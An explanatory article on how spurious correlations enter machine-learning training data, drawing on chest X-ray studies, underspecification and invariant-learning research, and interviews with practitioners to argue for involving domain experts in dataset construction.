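# Domain expertise in dataset construction: how spurious correlations enter training data and why they are missed

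## What a spurious correlation is and why test accuracy does not reveal it

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples. Dataset construction means choosing where those examples come from, deciding which properties to record, and labelling each one with the answer the model should learn to give. This work commonly falls to engineers who have no training in the subject the data describe. Domain experts, such as radiologists, microbiologists or park rangers, have working knowledge of the subject but may never look at the dataset, or may look at it without being able to tell what a model has learned from it.

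A model learns whatever predicts the answer, including patterns that an expert would immediately recognise as accidents of data collection. Researchers call these patterns spurious correlations. Most of the measured evidence about them is medical, and several of the best-documented cases involve chest X-rays.

### Training, testing and AUROC

In supervised training, an engineer starts with inputs that already have the right answer, or label, attached, such as chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A feature is any property of the input that could help predict the label, such as age in a table of patients or an unnamed pattern of pixels in an image. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers (about seven million in one widely used X-ray network) until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation, lowers the average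 error over all the training examples. Correct predictions lower that average equally, whether the model makes them for good or bad reasons.

Before training, engineers set aside part of the collection for a held-out test. They later score the model on it, which catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples. They usually set aside another part, the validation set, for choosing settings such as when to stop training. Both parts come from the same collection as the training data, whereas an external test uses data collected elsewhere, for instance at another hospital.

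The simplest score is accuracy, the share of correct predictions, but it misleads when one answer is rare. If 2% of patients are ill, a program that always answers "healthy" is 98% accurate. Medical papers therefore tend to report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a model that scores every positive case above every negative one gets 1.0.

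A spurious correlation is a statistical link between an input feature and the label that has no meaningful connection to the task and may disappear when the model is deployed. If a trained model relies on the correlation, it is called a shortcut. A model may ignore a spurious correlation in its training data, so finding one there does not prove that the model uses it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) recalls two documented shortcuts from image recognition. One classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and another recognised wolves by the snow behind them. (The better-known story of a military network that was meant to find tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones is best treated as a legend.) Held-out photographs from the same collection contain the same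 tags and snow, so a classifier that relies on them still scores well on the test.

### Two hospitals

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, and the disease is present in 400 of those from A and 20 of those from B. Suppose the held-out test set has the same proportions, and a rule scores each X-ray based only on the hospital tag in its corner, giving those from A a high score and those from B a low one.

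Of the 420 diseased patients in the pool, 400 come from A, so the rule's true-positive rate is 95%. Of the 1,580 healthy patients, 980 come from B, so its true-negative rate is 62%. For a rule with only two possible scores, the AUROC is the average of these two rates, about 0.79. The AUROC is also the probability that the rule ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, counting ties as half, and this gives the same number. In 59% of such pairs, the diseased patient is from A and the healthy one from B, and the rule ranks them correctly. In 39%, both come from the same hospital and tie. The rule ranks the remaining 2% wrongly. Within either hospital alone, every film has the same tag, so every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

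Real models combine the tag with some diagnostic skill, which makes the inflation harder to notice. Suppose a model separates sick from healthy patients with an AUROC of 0.80 within each hospital, and also ranks every film from A above every film from B. It scores about 0.90 on the pooled test. An engineer who sees only the pooled figure would overestimate the model's diagnostic ability by about ten points.

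Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this pattern in 158,323 chest X-rays. The images came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films, 1.2% of the NIH films and 1.0% of the Indiana films. The team also tested a model that ranked patients using only their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it reached an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH test.

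Their neural network, trained on both hospitals together, scored 0.931 on the same pooled test, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Networks trained and tested on a single hospital scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH. Pooling the data therefore did little to improve the network's ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones within a hospital, even though its pooled score was well above the scores for either hospital alone. On external films from Indiana, the pooled network scored 0.815, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885, though Indiana contributed only 39 cases of pneumonia.

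To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, the team built five artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They held the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, pooled held-out test | AUROC, external test in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
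| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced cohort produced the lowest held-out score and the highest external one. Anyone choosing among these five models by held-out AUROC would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the team changed one thing and both scores moved. The intervals for Indiana are wide, so the exact ordering of the external scores is less certain than the gap between held-out and external scores.

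Here the hospital is a confounder, a factor linked to both the input and the label, which creates a correlation between them. The link to the input was easy for a network to find. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films. The network used a metal token that technicians lay beside the patient to mark left and right. But when the team divided images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, so cropping the corners to remove the token would not have helped much.

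Spurious correlations can also arise within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department to help predict the diagnosis. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's films were archived with their colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected images by hand, though somebody who worked in that radiology department could presumably have told them beforehand. The same problem arises wherever sick and healthy cases come from different places, as they did in many COVID-19 X-ray datasets.

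### What makes a correlation spurious

The definition so far relies on the phrase "no meaningful connection to the task", which leaves open what counts as meaningful. Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it is not causal, whether it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both sides. That definition is too broad for this purpose. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon governs both, so the brightness of the night is a fair guide to the tide, even though altering the tide would not brighten the night. A model that used brightness to predict the tide might keep working for as long as the moon governs both.

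Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on the subject to find out what researchers mean by the word in practice. Only 12 of them (4%) relied on a causal definition. The rest, where they gave a reason at all, objected to a correlation on one or more of four grounds: that it would not generalise to new data (126 papers), that it was irrelevant to the task (104), that it was socially or ethically harmful (80), or that a human doing the same task would not use it (53). Bell and Wang use the pneumonia study to show that all four complaints can apply to a single model. (They describe the metal token as something that the pneumonia model itself had learned to detect. Zech and colleagues found it with the network that named the hospital; its effect on pneumonia predictions is an inference, though a well-supported one.)

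None of the four complaints can be checked by looking at the data alone. Relevance, for example, depends on whether the model's job is to read the lungs or to estimate how likely the patient is to be ill. A radiologist would say that a metal token is no sign of pneumonia, so the fact that a film came from a ward is irrelevant to reading the lungs. It is relevant to estimating the likelihood of illness, because most of the Mount Sinai films were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and physicians do take a patient's condition into account when they diagnose pneumonia. Bell and Wang make a similar point about ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They reproduce a photograph labelled "tench", a fish, in which an angler holds up his catch. The angler counts as irrelevant only because the permitted labels include "tench" but not "angler".

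Generalisation sounds more objective, until someone asks which new data the model has to handle. No correlation holds under every conceivable change. If the model from the invented example were to run for ever at hospitals A and B, and their disease rates stayed put, the tag would go on predicting disease. It fails at a third hospital, or when A opens an outpatient clinic, and knowing which of these is coming is knowledge about hospitals. There is also an awkward case in the other direction. Zech and colleagues point out that X-rays showing a collapsed lung often show the chest tube that doctors have inserted to treat it. A model that detects the tube could pass an external test in any hospital that treats collapsed lungs with tubes, and still miss the patient who has just arrived and has no tube yet. (This borders on leakage, the presence of information that would not legitimately be available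 when the model is used.)

Calling a feature unlike anything a human would use requires an account of how competent humans do the task. It also assumes that the system should copy them, which is doubtful when the aim is to outperform physicians. Judging a correlation by its harm requires deciding who counts as harmed. In the invented example, the tag rule misses all 20 patients at hospital B, which barely lowers the pooled score. The decision is harder with online comments. Abusive comments mention certain minorities more often than other comments do, and the correlation is stable, but a filter that uses it will also suppress harmless comments in which members of those minorities mention themselves. Nothing is wrong with the correlation by the standard of prediction, so someone has to decide that the filter must not use it.

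### Two causal stories, one dataset

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that an algorithm cannot, in general, replace these judgements by working out from the examples alone which features are dependable. They call a feature invariant if it directly causes the label, so that its relation to the label stays the same across environments. An environment is a set of circumstances, such as a hospital or a year. Spurious features are those whose relation to the label changes between environments.

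Their counter-example concerns whether a model should use shape or colour to predict an image's label. It uses an imagined dataset of 10,000 images of the digits 0 and 1, coloured red or green, each labelled 0 or 1. One colour stands for 0 and the other for 1. Both shape and colour agree with the label in 6,375 images, only shape agrees in 1,125, only colour agrees in 2,125, and neither agrees in 375.

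Suppose that shape is the cause. The label follows the shape 75% of the time, and the images are then coloured to match the label 80% of the time in one batch and 90% in the other, or 85% overall. Both features agree with the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of images, as observed. Now suppose that colour is the cause. The label follows the colour 85% of the time, and the shape then matches the label in 80% of one batch and 70% of the other, or 75% overall. All four combinations of agreement and disagreement are as frequent as before, so the pooled datasets are identical and collecting more images would not show which feature is the cause. Knowing which batch each image came from would, because the causal feature matches the label at the same rate in both batches, while the other feature's rate changes.

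Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested models on a new batch in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Uses batch information | Test accuracy when shape is the cause | Test accuracy when colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
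| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from Failure and EIIL are meant to make models robust without annotation, by using a preliminary model's behaviour to infer which examples are unusual. Each does well on one dataset and badly on a version with the reliable and spurious features swapped. EIIL in effect assumes that shape is the reliable feature, so it fails badly on the dataset where shape is spurious.

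The general theorem assumes that some causal model generated the data, that the invariant features are the direct causes of the label, and that the spurious features bear some relation to the label. It also assumes that the learner sees only pairs of inputs and labels pooled from several environments, with nothing to show which environment each pair came from. Under those conditions, there is always another causal model that produces exactly the same distribution and in which at least part of what was spurious becomes invariant. People can often reject this alternative as absurd because they know, for example, that a metal token does not cause pneumonia, but that knowledge is not in the pixels or the labels. The theorem allows for algorithms with a built-in preference that happens to suit the problem, but it rules out an algorithm that works without such a match.

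The rest of the paper explains what extra information is enough to identify the invariant features. Each example comes with side information Z, such as the date or place of collection, which the algorithm may use to sort examples into environments. Lin and colleagues set two conditions. First, once the invariant features are known, no sorting by Z may add information about the label. Formally, H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v), where H measures remaining uncertainty, Y is the label, X_v the invariant features and ρ the sorting. Second, for every spurious feature there must be some sorting under which its link to the label changes. These conditions suffice given some technical assumptions (a sufficiently flexible model, features that each carry information of their own, and a penalty for unstable features that remains when other features are added), and if either condition fails, the method can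 go wrong. The guarantee covers selecting features from a list and linear combinations of them, but not deep networks in general. The paper also shows that a sorting that encodes the labels or the individual examples violates the first condition, so an algorithm cannot create Z by giving each example its own weight.

Deciding whether a given Z qualifies takes knowledge of the subject, because Z must be neither a cause nor an effect of the label. In one test, models classified land cover from satellite data, with all test locations in Africa. Standard training reached 58.3% accuracy, sorting by latitude and longitude reached 66.1%, and sorting by climate reached only 62.5%. Lin and colleagues say the difference arises because climate itself carries information about what grows on the land. EIIL, which uses no side information, reached 64.8%, so its built-in preference suited this problem.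 For X-rays, the hospital of origin would probably break the rule because of the Mount Sinai data, although it looks like an ideal Z. The program that labelled those films counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist's report raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two collections used. The same lungs could therefore receive different labels in different hospitals, and the hospital would then carry information about the label that is not in the lungs.

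### Equal scores, different features

In the pooled X-ray data, the shortcut raised the held-out score, so training was likely to favour it. Held-out scores can also fail by not distinguishing between different models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many different models with equally good held-out performance. Which model an engineer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training.

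The plainest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. In a standard textbook model, an outbreak depends on a transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so epidemiologists can estimate only that difference from early case counts. A transmission rate of 0.5 a day with 5 infectious days gives growth of 0.3 a day, as does a rate of 0.4 with 10 infectious days. Both fit the first weeks equally well, but about 23% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show pairs whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists address this by using knowledge from other sources, such as how long patients shed virus and how often people meet.

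Neural networks can also perform almost equally well on a test while differing in how much they rely on gender. The team trained 100 copies of a language model to rate how similar two sentences are, using the same architecture and data but different random seeds. On the held-out test, the copies' ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then had each copy compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", for many professions, and checked whether the difference between the two ratings followed the actual share of women in each job. That correlation was 0.3 for some copies and 0.7 for others.

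The same result appeared in ten eye-disease models, which again differed only in random seed. They performed alike on retinal photographs from cameras that had supplied the training data. On 287 photographs from a camera type absent from training, their AUROCs varied significantly more than on the standard test. Two models that the team examined closely had assigned very similar probabilities on the standard test but diverged on the new camera type.

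When a training process is merely underspecified, a model that ignores the shortcut can match the others on the held-out test. When the shortcut does predict the label in the collected data, as the hospital did for pneumonia, removing it will lower the held-out score, and an engineer with no other information will conclude that the fix made the model worse. The score does not identify the shortcut in either case. D'Amour and colleagues found the differences between models because they thought to vary cameras and professions, and such tests depend on someone knowing which factors to vary.

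### Training methods that promise to do without annotation

Much research nevertheless aims to remove shortcuts without anyone labelling them. The best-known method, *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), trains an ordinary model briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and then trains a second model in which those examples count many times over. The idea is that a briefly trained model will have learned the shortcut and little else, so most of its mistakes will be on examples where the shortcut fails.

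"Just Train Twice" tests its method on several datasets, including Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background scores lowest. Standard training scored 97.3% on average and 72.6% on the worst group, while Just Train Twice scored 93.3% and 86.7%. A method given the background of every training picture reached 91.4% on the worst group, so Just Train Twice closed most of the gap without that information.

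The method works if the shortcut is easier to learn than the real signal. This is often true of backgrounds, watermarks and single words, but it is still an assumption about the subject matter. When the easy feature is the right one, the method will give extra weight to the wrong examples. The digits whose labels follow their colour are a small example of this.

The method also depends on group labels for choosing its settings, which is easier to overlook. Liu and colleagues chose how long to train the first model, and how much extra weight to give its mistakes, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set in which every picture was labelled with its group. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds, and from 81.1% to 40.6% on a task of recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Standard training did better than this,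 with 72.6% and 47.2%, although its settings had also been chosen using group labels.

The method does not need many such labels. On Waterbirds, a validation set of 119 pictures did as well as the full one, and anyone can label 119 backgrounds in an afternoon. The hard part is knowing that the background is the thing to label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a practitioner must already be aware of the spurious correlation and define the groups accordingly, and they expect this to be difficult in real applications.

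Later work has not clearly avoided this problem. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares a range of methods, some of which use no group labels in training, but selects the final version of each by worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender tested harsher, more realistic conditions, with little data and a shortcut that held almost as strongly in the validation set as in the training set. So few examples contradicted the shortcut that choosing between models became unreliable, and an automated tool for finding the groups performed poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

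The newest papers make bolder claims. *UNMASK* (2026) automatically searches for shortcuts in text classifiers and builds balanced groups from what it finds, without human annotation, but its validation relies on earlier research that had already identified the spurious features. In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide each class into clusters in several different numerical representations of the data and treat the clusters as stand-ins for possible biases. They report better worst-group accuracy on seven benchmarks covering images, language, speech and medical scans. But a cluster within the class "pneumonia" could equally correspond to a hospital or to a real form of the disease, so an algorithm that discounts clusters needs some reason to think it has found a hospital. Worst-group accuracy can also be measured on a benchmark only because someone has already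 identified the groups.

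## Who makes decisions about data, and when experts are asked

Outside benchmarks, nobody has identified the groups in advance, so the outcome depends on who makes decisions about the data and what they know about the subject. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed developers who often had to make these decisions in fields they did not know.

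Someone has to define the ground truth, meaning the answers that the model will treat as correct. One developer in India, whose ground truth was an insurer's past decisions to accept or reject claims, estimated that 10 to 15% of these labels were wrong, and nobody could correct them. Someone also has to choose the features, and to do that for poaching or premature birth, they need some idea of what leads to it.

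When engineers clean data, they discard records, correct values and merge tables, and each step assumes they know what an entry means. A blank in a medical table might mean that nobody ran the test, that nobody recorded the result, or that the result was negative. Someone also has to judge whether the sample is representative, and what counts as representative depends on the field. Some developers relied on experts for this, for example to learn how carcinomas vary between populations in West Africa, or how defects in farm produce vary with crop variety and region.

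### Data cascades

Sambasivan and colleagues, all at Google, interviewed 53 AI practitioners between May and July 2020, for about 75 minutes each. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 on the United States, and 14 on East and West Africa, mostly Nigeria. Their projects included health, farming, climate, credit, road safety and wildlife. The researchers studied data cascades, which they define as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". Cascades become more expensive to fix the longer they go unnoticed. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% two or more. The researchers sorted the cascades by cause.

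| What set off the cascade | All 53 | India | East and West Africa | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A messy or changing physical world | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Inadequate domain expertise | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

The regional figures are based on very few people. For domain expertise, they are 4 out of 16 people in the United States and 8 out of 14 in Africa. American developers mostly started from existing sources, such as satellite images and public datasets, while most of the others collected data from scratch. That may explain some of the difference, though developers who download a finished dataset also have fewer chances to discover what they don't know about it.

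Several of the teams worked with domain experts, but the experts mostly collected data or helped with troubleshooting. Developers tended to assume their data was reliable and representative, and mostly approached experts only once the model was not working as intended.

The clearest case is a wildlife project in India, where a team built and deployed a model to predict where poachers were likely to strike. Patrollers who knew the area objected that the predicted locations were wrong. The team then worked more closely with them and learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the dataset. By then the predictions were already in use, and because the patrols were short of resources, a wrong prediction could concentrate them in one area and leave poachers free in another.

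The team could not have found the problem with a held-out test, because the same attacks would have been missing from it. Developers of wildlife models told Sambasivan and colleagues that they had to go back for information they had never recorded: where poaching usually happened, where the water sources were, which land was farmland and which was forest, and whether a given person was a villager, a wildlife professional or a poacher. A patroller could presumably have listed most of this at the start.

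Nobody asks experts on the first day partly because developers are rewarded for other work. Developers said that new models lead to publications and jobs, whereas work on data is slow and hard for others to see. The experts also have their own jobs, and teams often added data collection to the duties of nurses, patrollers and farmers without paying them adequately for it. One community health worker in India had stopped making an effort because her salary stayed at 3,000 rupees a month whatever she did. Experts may also not know what a model needs. In another Indian health project, 25 to 30% of the doctors' recordings were useless because they were shorter than ten minutes, and the team had to explain to the doctors why the length mattered.

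The researchers recruited people who worked on high-stakes applications through professional networks, personal contacts and referrals, so the 92% applies to these 53 people and is not an estimate for machine learning as a whole. Because the pandemic kept the researchers from watching anyone at work, they relied on the developers' own accounts. The study does not include the experts' accounts. The teams with the fewest cascades worked closely with experts, but they also ran their models often, kept clear documentation and monitored incoming data. The interviews cannot separate the effects of these habits.

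The 43.4% includes problems other than spurious correlations, such as wrong labels, missing features and unrepresentative samples, any of which can damage a model without creating a shortcut. Some of the most recognisable shortcuts appear under "physical world" instead. One developer explained that a model could mistake an out-of-focus image, or one with a drop of oil on it, for cancer. Another developer's model, which compared satellite images from before and after a possible landslide, mistook new houses, clouds and growing vegetation for landslides. The share of projects with a shortcut could therefore be higher or lower than 43.4%.

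### What researchers ask of experts

Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers on developing a machine-learning system that refer to experts or non-experts in the title. They found no explicit criterion for who counted as an expert in 51 of the papers, and in 29 of those they could not infer one from the context either. When they could identify the basis for expertise, it was usually a profession (31 papers) or a qualification (30), and less often experience on the job (20), with some papers counted more than once. In one paper, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate.

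Díaz and Smith also counted 44 instances in which experts took part in data collection, typically by labelling or supplying examples. Experts helped to choose the variables in only four instances, and helped to decide what the system should predict in only four. Only 18 papers involved experts in more than one phase of the work.

This matters because labelling is a poor position from which to notice a confounder. Suppose that a radiologist labels all 2,000 films from the two invented hospitals and makes no mistakes. The hospital tag still predicts the disease exactly as well as before, because the problem lies in how the engineers combined the films and not in any single label. A radiologist who sees the films one at a time, in random order and perhaps with the tags cropped out, has no way of knowing that nearly all the sick patients came from hospital A. The same radiologist might have noticed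 at once if someone had asked where the films came from. (Engineers assembled many COVID-19 X-ray datasets without any radiologist at all.)

Díaz and Smith searched only titles, so they selected papers that emphasize expertise. Machine-learning papers in general probably involve experts less, although some teams will have consulted a colleague without mentioning it.

A project can also consult the wrong expert. Díaz and Smith describe an experiment by Patton and colleagues (2019) in which social work students and members of the local community labelled Twitter posts that might predict violence. The community members recognised details of gang interactions that the students missed, even though the students had formal training and community members had prepared them for the task. The best person to ask about how data arose is often someone who was there when it was produced. For example, a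 technician who runs the scanners may know more about inverted films than a senior radiologist.

### An interview about where the data came from

Clemens-Sewall, Rafkin and Cervantes, in *Domain Knowledge Elicitation for Data Curation to Promote Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence*, propose twelve questions for data scientists to ask experts. Four concern the task and how people do it now. Five concern the features and labels, including what a missing value means and how the measuring equipment might distort the data. The last three concern differences between the dataset and the place where the system will run. For example, if all the images come from tropical seas and the system will operate in the Arctic, those images can't be used to test it on sea ice.

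Their questions are written for a dataset that already exists, and they barely cover why these particular cases entered it. An interview designed to find spurious correlations would start with that, and would cover how each record came to exist, who or what was measured and why, what equipment people used, what they did before assigning the label, and what will look different in use.

Suppose that engineers building a poaching model interview a patroller before training it. Their dataset divides a park into one-kilometre squares. For each square and week, it lists the terrain, the distance to the ranger station, the number of patrol visits, and whether anyone recorded an attack. The park and its figures are invented.

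They first ask how an attack gets recorded. The patroller answers that somebody walks through the square and finds a snare or a carcass. A square with no recorded attack may therefore have had no poaching, or no patrol. Suppose half the squares are near the station and half are remote, and in one season poachers strike 20 times in the near half and 60 times in the remote half. Patrols find 80% of the attacks near the station but only 10% of the remote ones, so the dataset contains 16 near attacks and 6 remote ones. A model trained on this data will learn that poachers prefer the area near the station, although the real risk is three times higher in the remote half, and a held-out test set from the same records will not reveal the error.

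Next they ask who appears in the data and why. If the team counts every unidentified person on camera as a suspected poacher, squares with farmland will look dangerous because villagers work there.

The question about equipment has a real precedent. A developer of a wildlife model in the United States told Sambasivan and colleagues that field staff often forgot to reset a GPS app, so it logged their position every hour instead of every five minutes. At a walking pace of four kilometres an hour, the recorded positions would be four kilometres apart instead of about 330 metres. In the invented park, a patrol could cross several squares without being recorded in any of them, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that nobody had visited them.

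The patroller also explains that when an informant reports poachers, the station sends extra patrols to look for them. The number of visits in a week therefore predicts recorded attacks very well, but it is useless for deciding where to send patrols next week, because those visits have not happened yet. This is leakage, and an engineer would have trouble seeing it in the table, where the number of visits looks like any other column.

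Finally, once the model is in use, its predictions will determine where patrols go. New records will come mainly from the patrolled squares, so retraining on those records will tend to confirm the earlier predictions. Meanwhile, poachers may move to the squares that patrols have left.

The engineers can act on most of this. They can mark unvisited squares as unknown, remove the current week's visits from the features, and check the GPS settings. They can also correct for how thoroughly each area is patrolled by dividing the recorded attacks by the detection rate, which gives 20 attacks near the station (16 ÷ 0.8) and 60 in the remote half (6 ÷ 0.1). That correction depends on the detection rates, which in practice would be somebody's estimate. If patrols find 20% of the remote attacks instead of 10%, the figure for the remote half drops from 60 to 30. The remote half still comes out as more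 dangerous, but by much less.

Such questions are most useful before data collection, because some confounders cannot be removed afterwards. For *Building Better Datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset creators, including Gould, who worked on IKEA Assembly, a set of recordings of people assembling furniture. His team filmed in five environments and had different people assemble different furniture in the same room, so that a model could not infer the activity from the room. If they had filmed each piece of furniture in a separate room, no later analysis of the recordings could have shown whether a model recognised the furniture or the room.

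The same team knew about another weakness but lacked the resources to fix it. Most of the participants were computer science students in their early twenties, and only a quarter were women. An existing program for estimating body posture was less accurate for the women. The team suspected differences in clothing, including the headscarves that some participants wore, which were rare in the data used to train such programs.

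### The bitter lesson

Many AI researchers would doubt that expert knowledge is worth this much trouble, and they have a good deal of history on their side. Frederick Jelinek ran IBM's speech-recognition group, which consisted mostly of engineers and physicists. In 1988 he told a workshop, "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves." (He later chose the title *Some of my Best Friends are Linguists* (2005) partly to dispel the impression that he disliked them.)

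Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that throughout the history of AI, researchers have repeatedly built their understanding of a subject into their systems. This helped at first, but progress then stalled, and more general methods using far more computation eventually overtook them. Chess researchers tried to capture how people understand the game, but in 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world champion. Go followed about twenty years later, with search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Even Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, a reply published a week later, grants that Sutton has many good examples.

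Sutton does not discuss spurious correlations, but one can extend his argument to them. Expert advice may well improve a model trained on films from two hospitals, and he predicts early improvements of this kind. But experts are slow and expensive, and consulting them takes time that could be spent collecting more data. With films from 500 hospitals, the quirks of any one scanner would help the model with few patients, while the signs of disease would recur everywhere. Experts can also be wrong about which features matter, and an engineer who defers to them may discard useful ones.

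However, Sutton's best examples do not depend on haphazardly collected records. The rules of chess and Go determine who has won, and a program can play as many new games as needed under the same rules that apply in a real match, so the data has no gaps caused by uneven record-keeping. Speech and photographs are less tidy, but almost anyone can check a transcript or say whether a picture shows a horse. The engineers were therefore competent judges of their own data, although they could still overlook a copyright tag.

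More data removes a spurious correlation only if the correlation does not hold in the new data. Ten seasons of the same patrols would turn 16 and 6 recorded attacks into 160 and 60, and the model would become more confident in the wrong answer. In the pneumonia study, adding a second hospital made hospital identity a useful clue. Someone has to decide what kind of data to add, and Sutton's argument doesn't help with that choice.

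It therefore helps to separate knowledge built into a model from knowledge used to choose and check its data. Sutton objects to building in theories of how to do the task, such as what makes a strong chess position or which edges make up an object. A patroller who mentions that nobody visits the northern squares in the rainy season is telling the engineers what their records measure, not offering a theory of poaching. The engineers can still use the largest and most general model they can afford.

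This answers a good part of the objection, but the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate cleanly. Correcting for patrol coverage puts a human estimate into the training data, and any error in that estimate will affect the model. Clemens-Sewall and colleagues also suggest asking which combinations of features would matter most to a trained analyst, which is close to the sort of advice that Sutton expects to lose in the long run. An engineer persuaded by Sutton could reasonably spend most of the interview on where the records came from and leave the weighing of features to training.

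Sometimes a general method can replace the expert's estimates. If rangers patrolled a few randomly chosen squares each week, the engineers could compare near and remote areas without an estimate of how often patrols visit each, although snares might still be harder to find in dense forest. But somebody would first have to realise that the existing records depend on where patrols go, and then persuade a short-staffed park to spend days patrolling squares where nobody expects to find snares.

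## Choosing sources and comparison groups: COVID-19 chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratory tests were scarce and could take days, while almost every hospital had an X-ray machine. Hundreds of teams tried to train models to detect the disease from chest X-rays or CT scans. Many had very few images of patients with COVID-19, so they collected those wherever they could and took images of people without the disease from older datasets.

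Engineers often took COVID-positive images from a public repository that Cohen and colleagues had built from figures in scientific papers and from websites. For negative images, they often used a large public collection from the NIH hospital that also appears in the pneumonia study. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) tested what a network would learn from this combination. Its dataset combined 408 positive images of 262 patients from the repository with 112,120 negative images of 30,805 patients from the NIH.

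In the invented two-hospital example, 40% of patients at one hospital and 2% at the other were ill. Here the figures are 100% and 0%, which DeGrave and colleagues call worst-case confounding. Any consistent difference between the two sources, however trivial, predicts the diagnosis perfectly, so a model that recognised only the source would get an AUROC of 1.0 on a held-out test set.

### What a radiologist would have objected to

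Tizhoosh and Fratesi (2020), in *COVID-19, AI enthusiasts, and toy datasets*, complained that engineers were assembling medical images without consulting any clinician. The paper is a short opinion piece with no measurements, but it is easy to check its claim that some engineers had mixed a few adult COVID-19 images with many X-rays of children who had bacterial pneumonia.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found that 16 of the 61 studies they examined closely used a dataset by Kermany and colleagues as the comparison group. The patients in that dataset were between one and five years old. A small child's ribcage differs from an adult's in size and shape, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. The papers commonly did not mention the patients' ages. Many also credited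 the dataset to the wrong person, because the researchers had downloaded a copy from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. An engineer who downloaded a folder named "pneumonia" could easily have missed that the X-rays were of young children, though a radiologist would have known after opening a few files.

Images cropped from publications often show severe or unusual cases, because doctors tend to publish those, whereas a diagnostic model is most useful early in the disease. Tizhoosh and Fratesi list the phases of lung changes, from hazy patches in the first days to denser and more widespread abnormalities later, and want a dataset to cover them all. Published figures may also contain arrows pointing to the abnormality. In DeGrave and colleagues' dataset, such annotations appeared only on COVID-19-positive images.

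A radiologist would also have asked about the projection, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body. Patients who can stand usually face away from the X-ray source, which gives a posteroanterior (PA) view. For patients too ill to stand, staff take an anteroposterior (AP) view from the front, often with a portable machine. The view is therefore a clue to how ill the patient is, apart from how the lungs look. The printed or metal left and right markers, which had identified hospitals in the pneumonia study, also varied between the COVID-19 sources.

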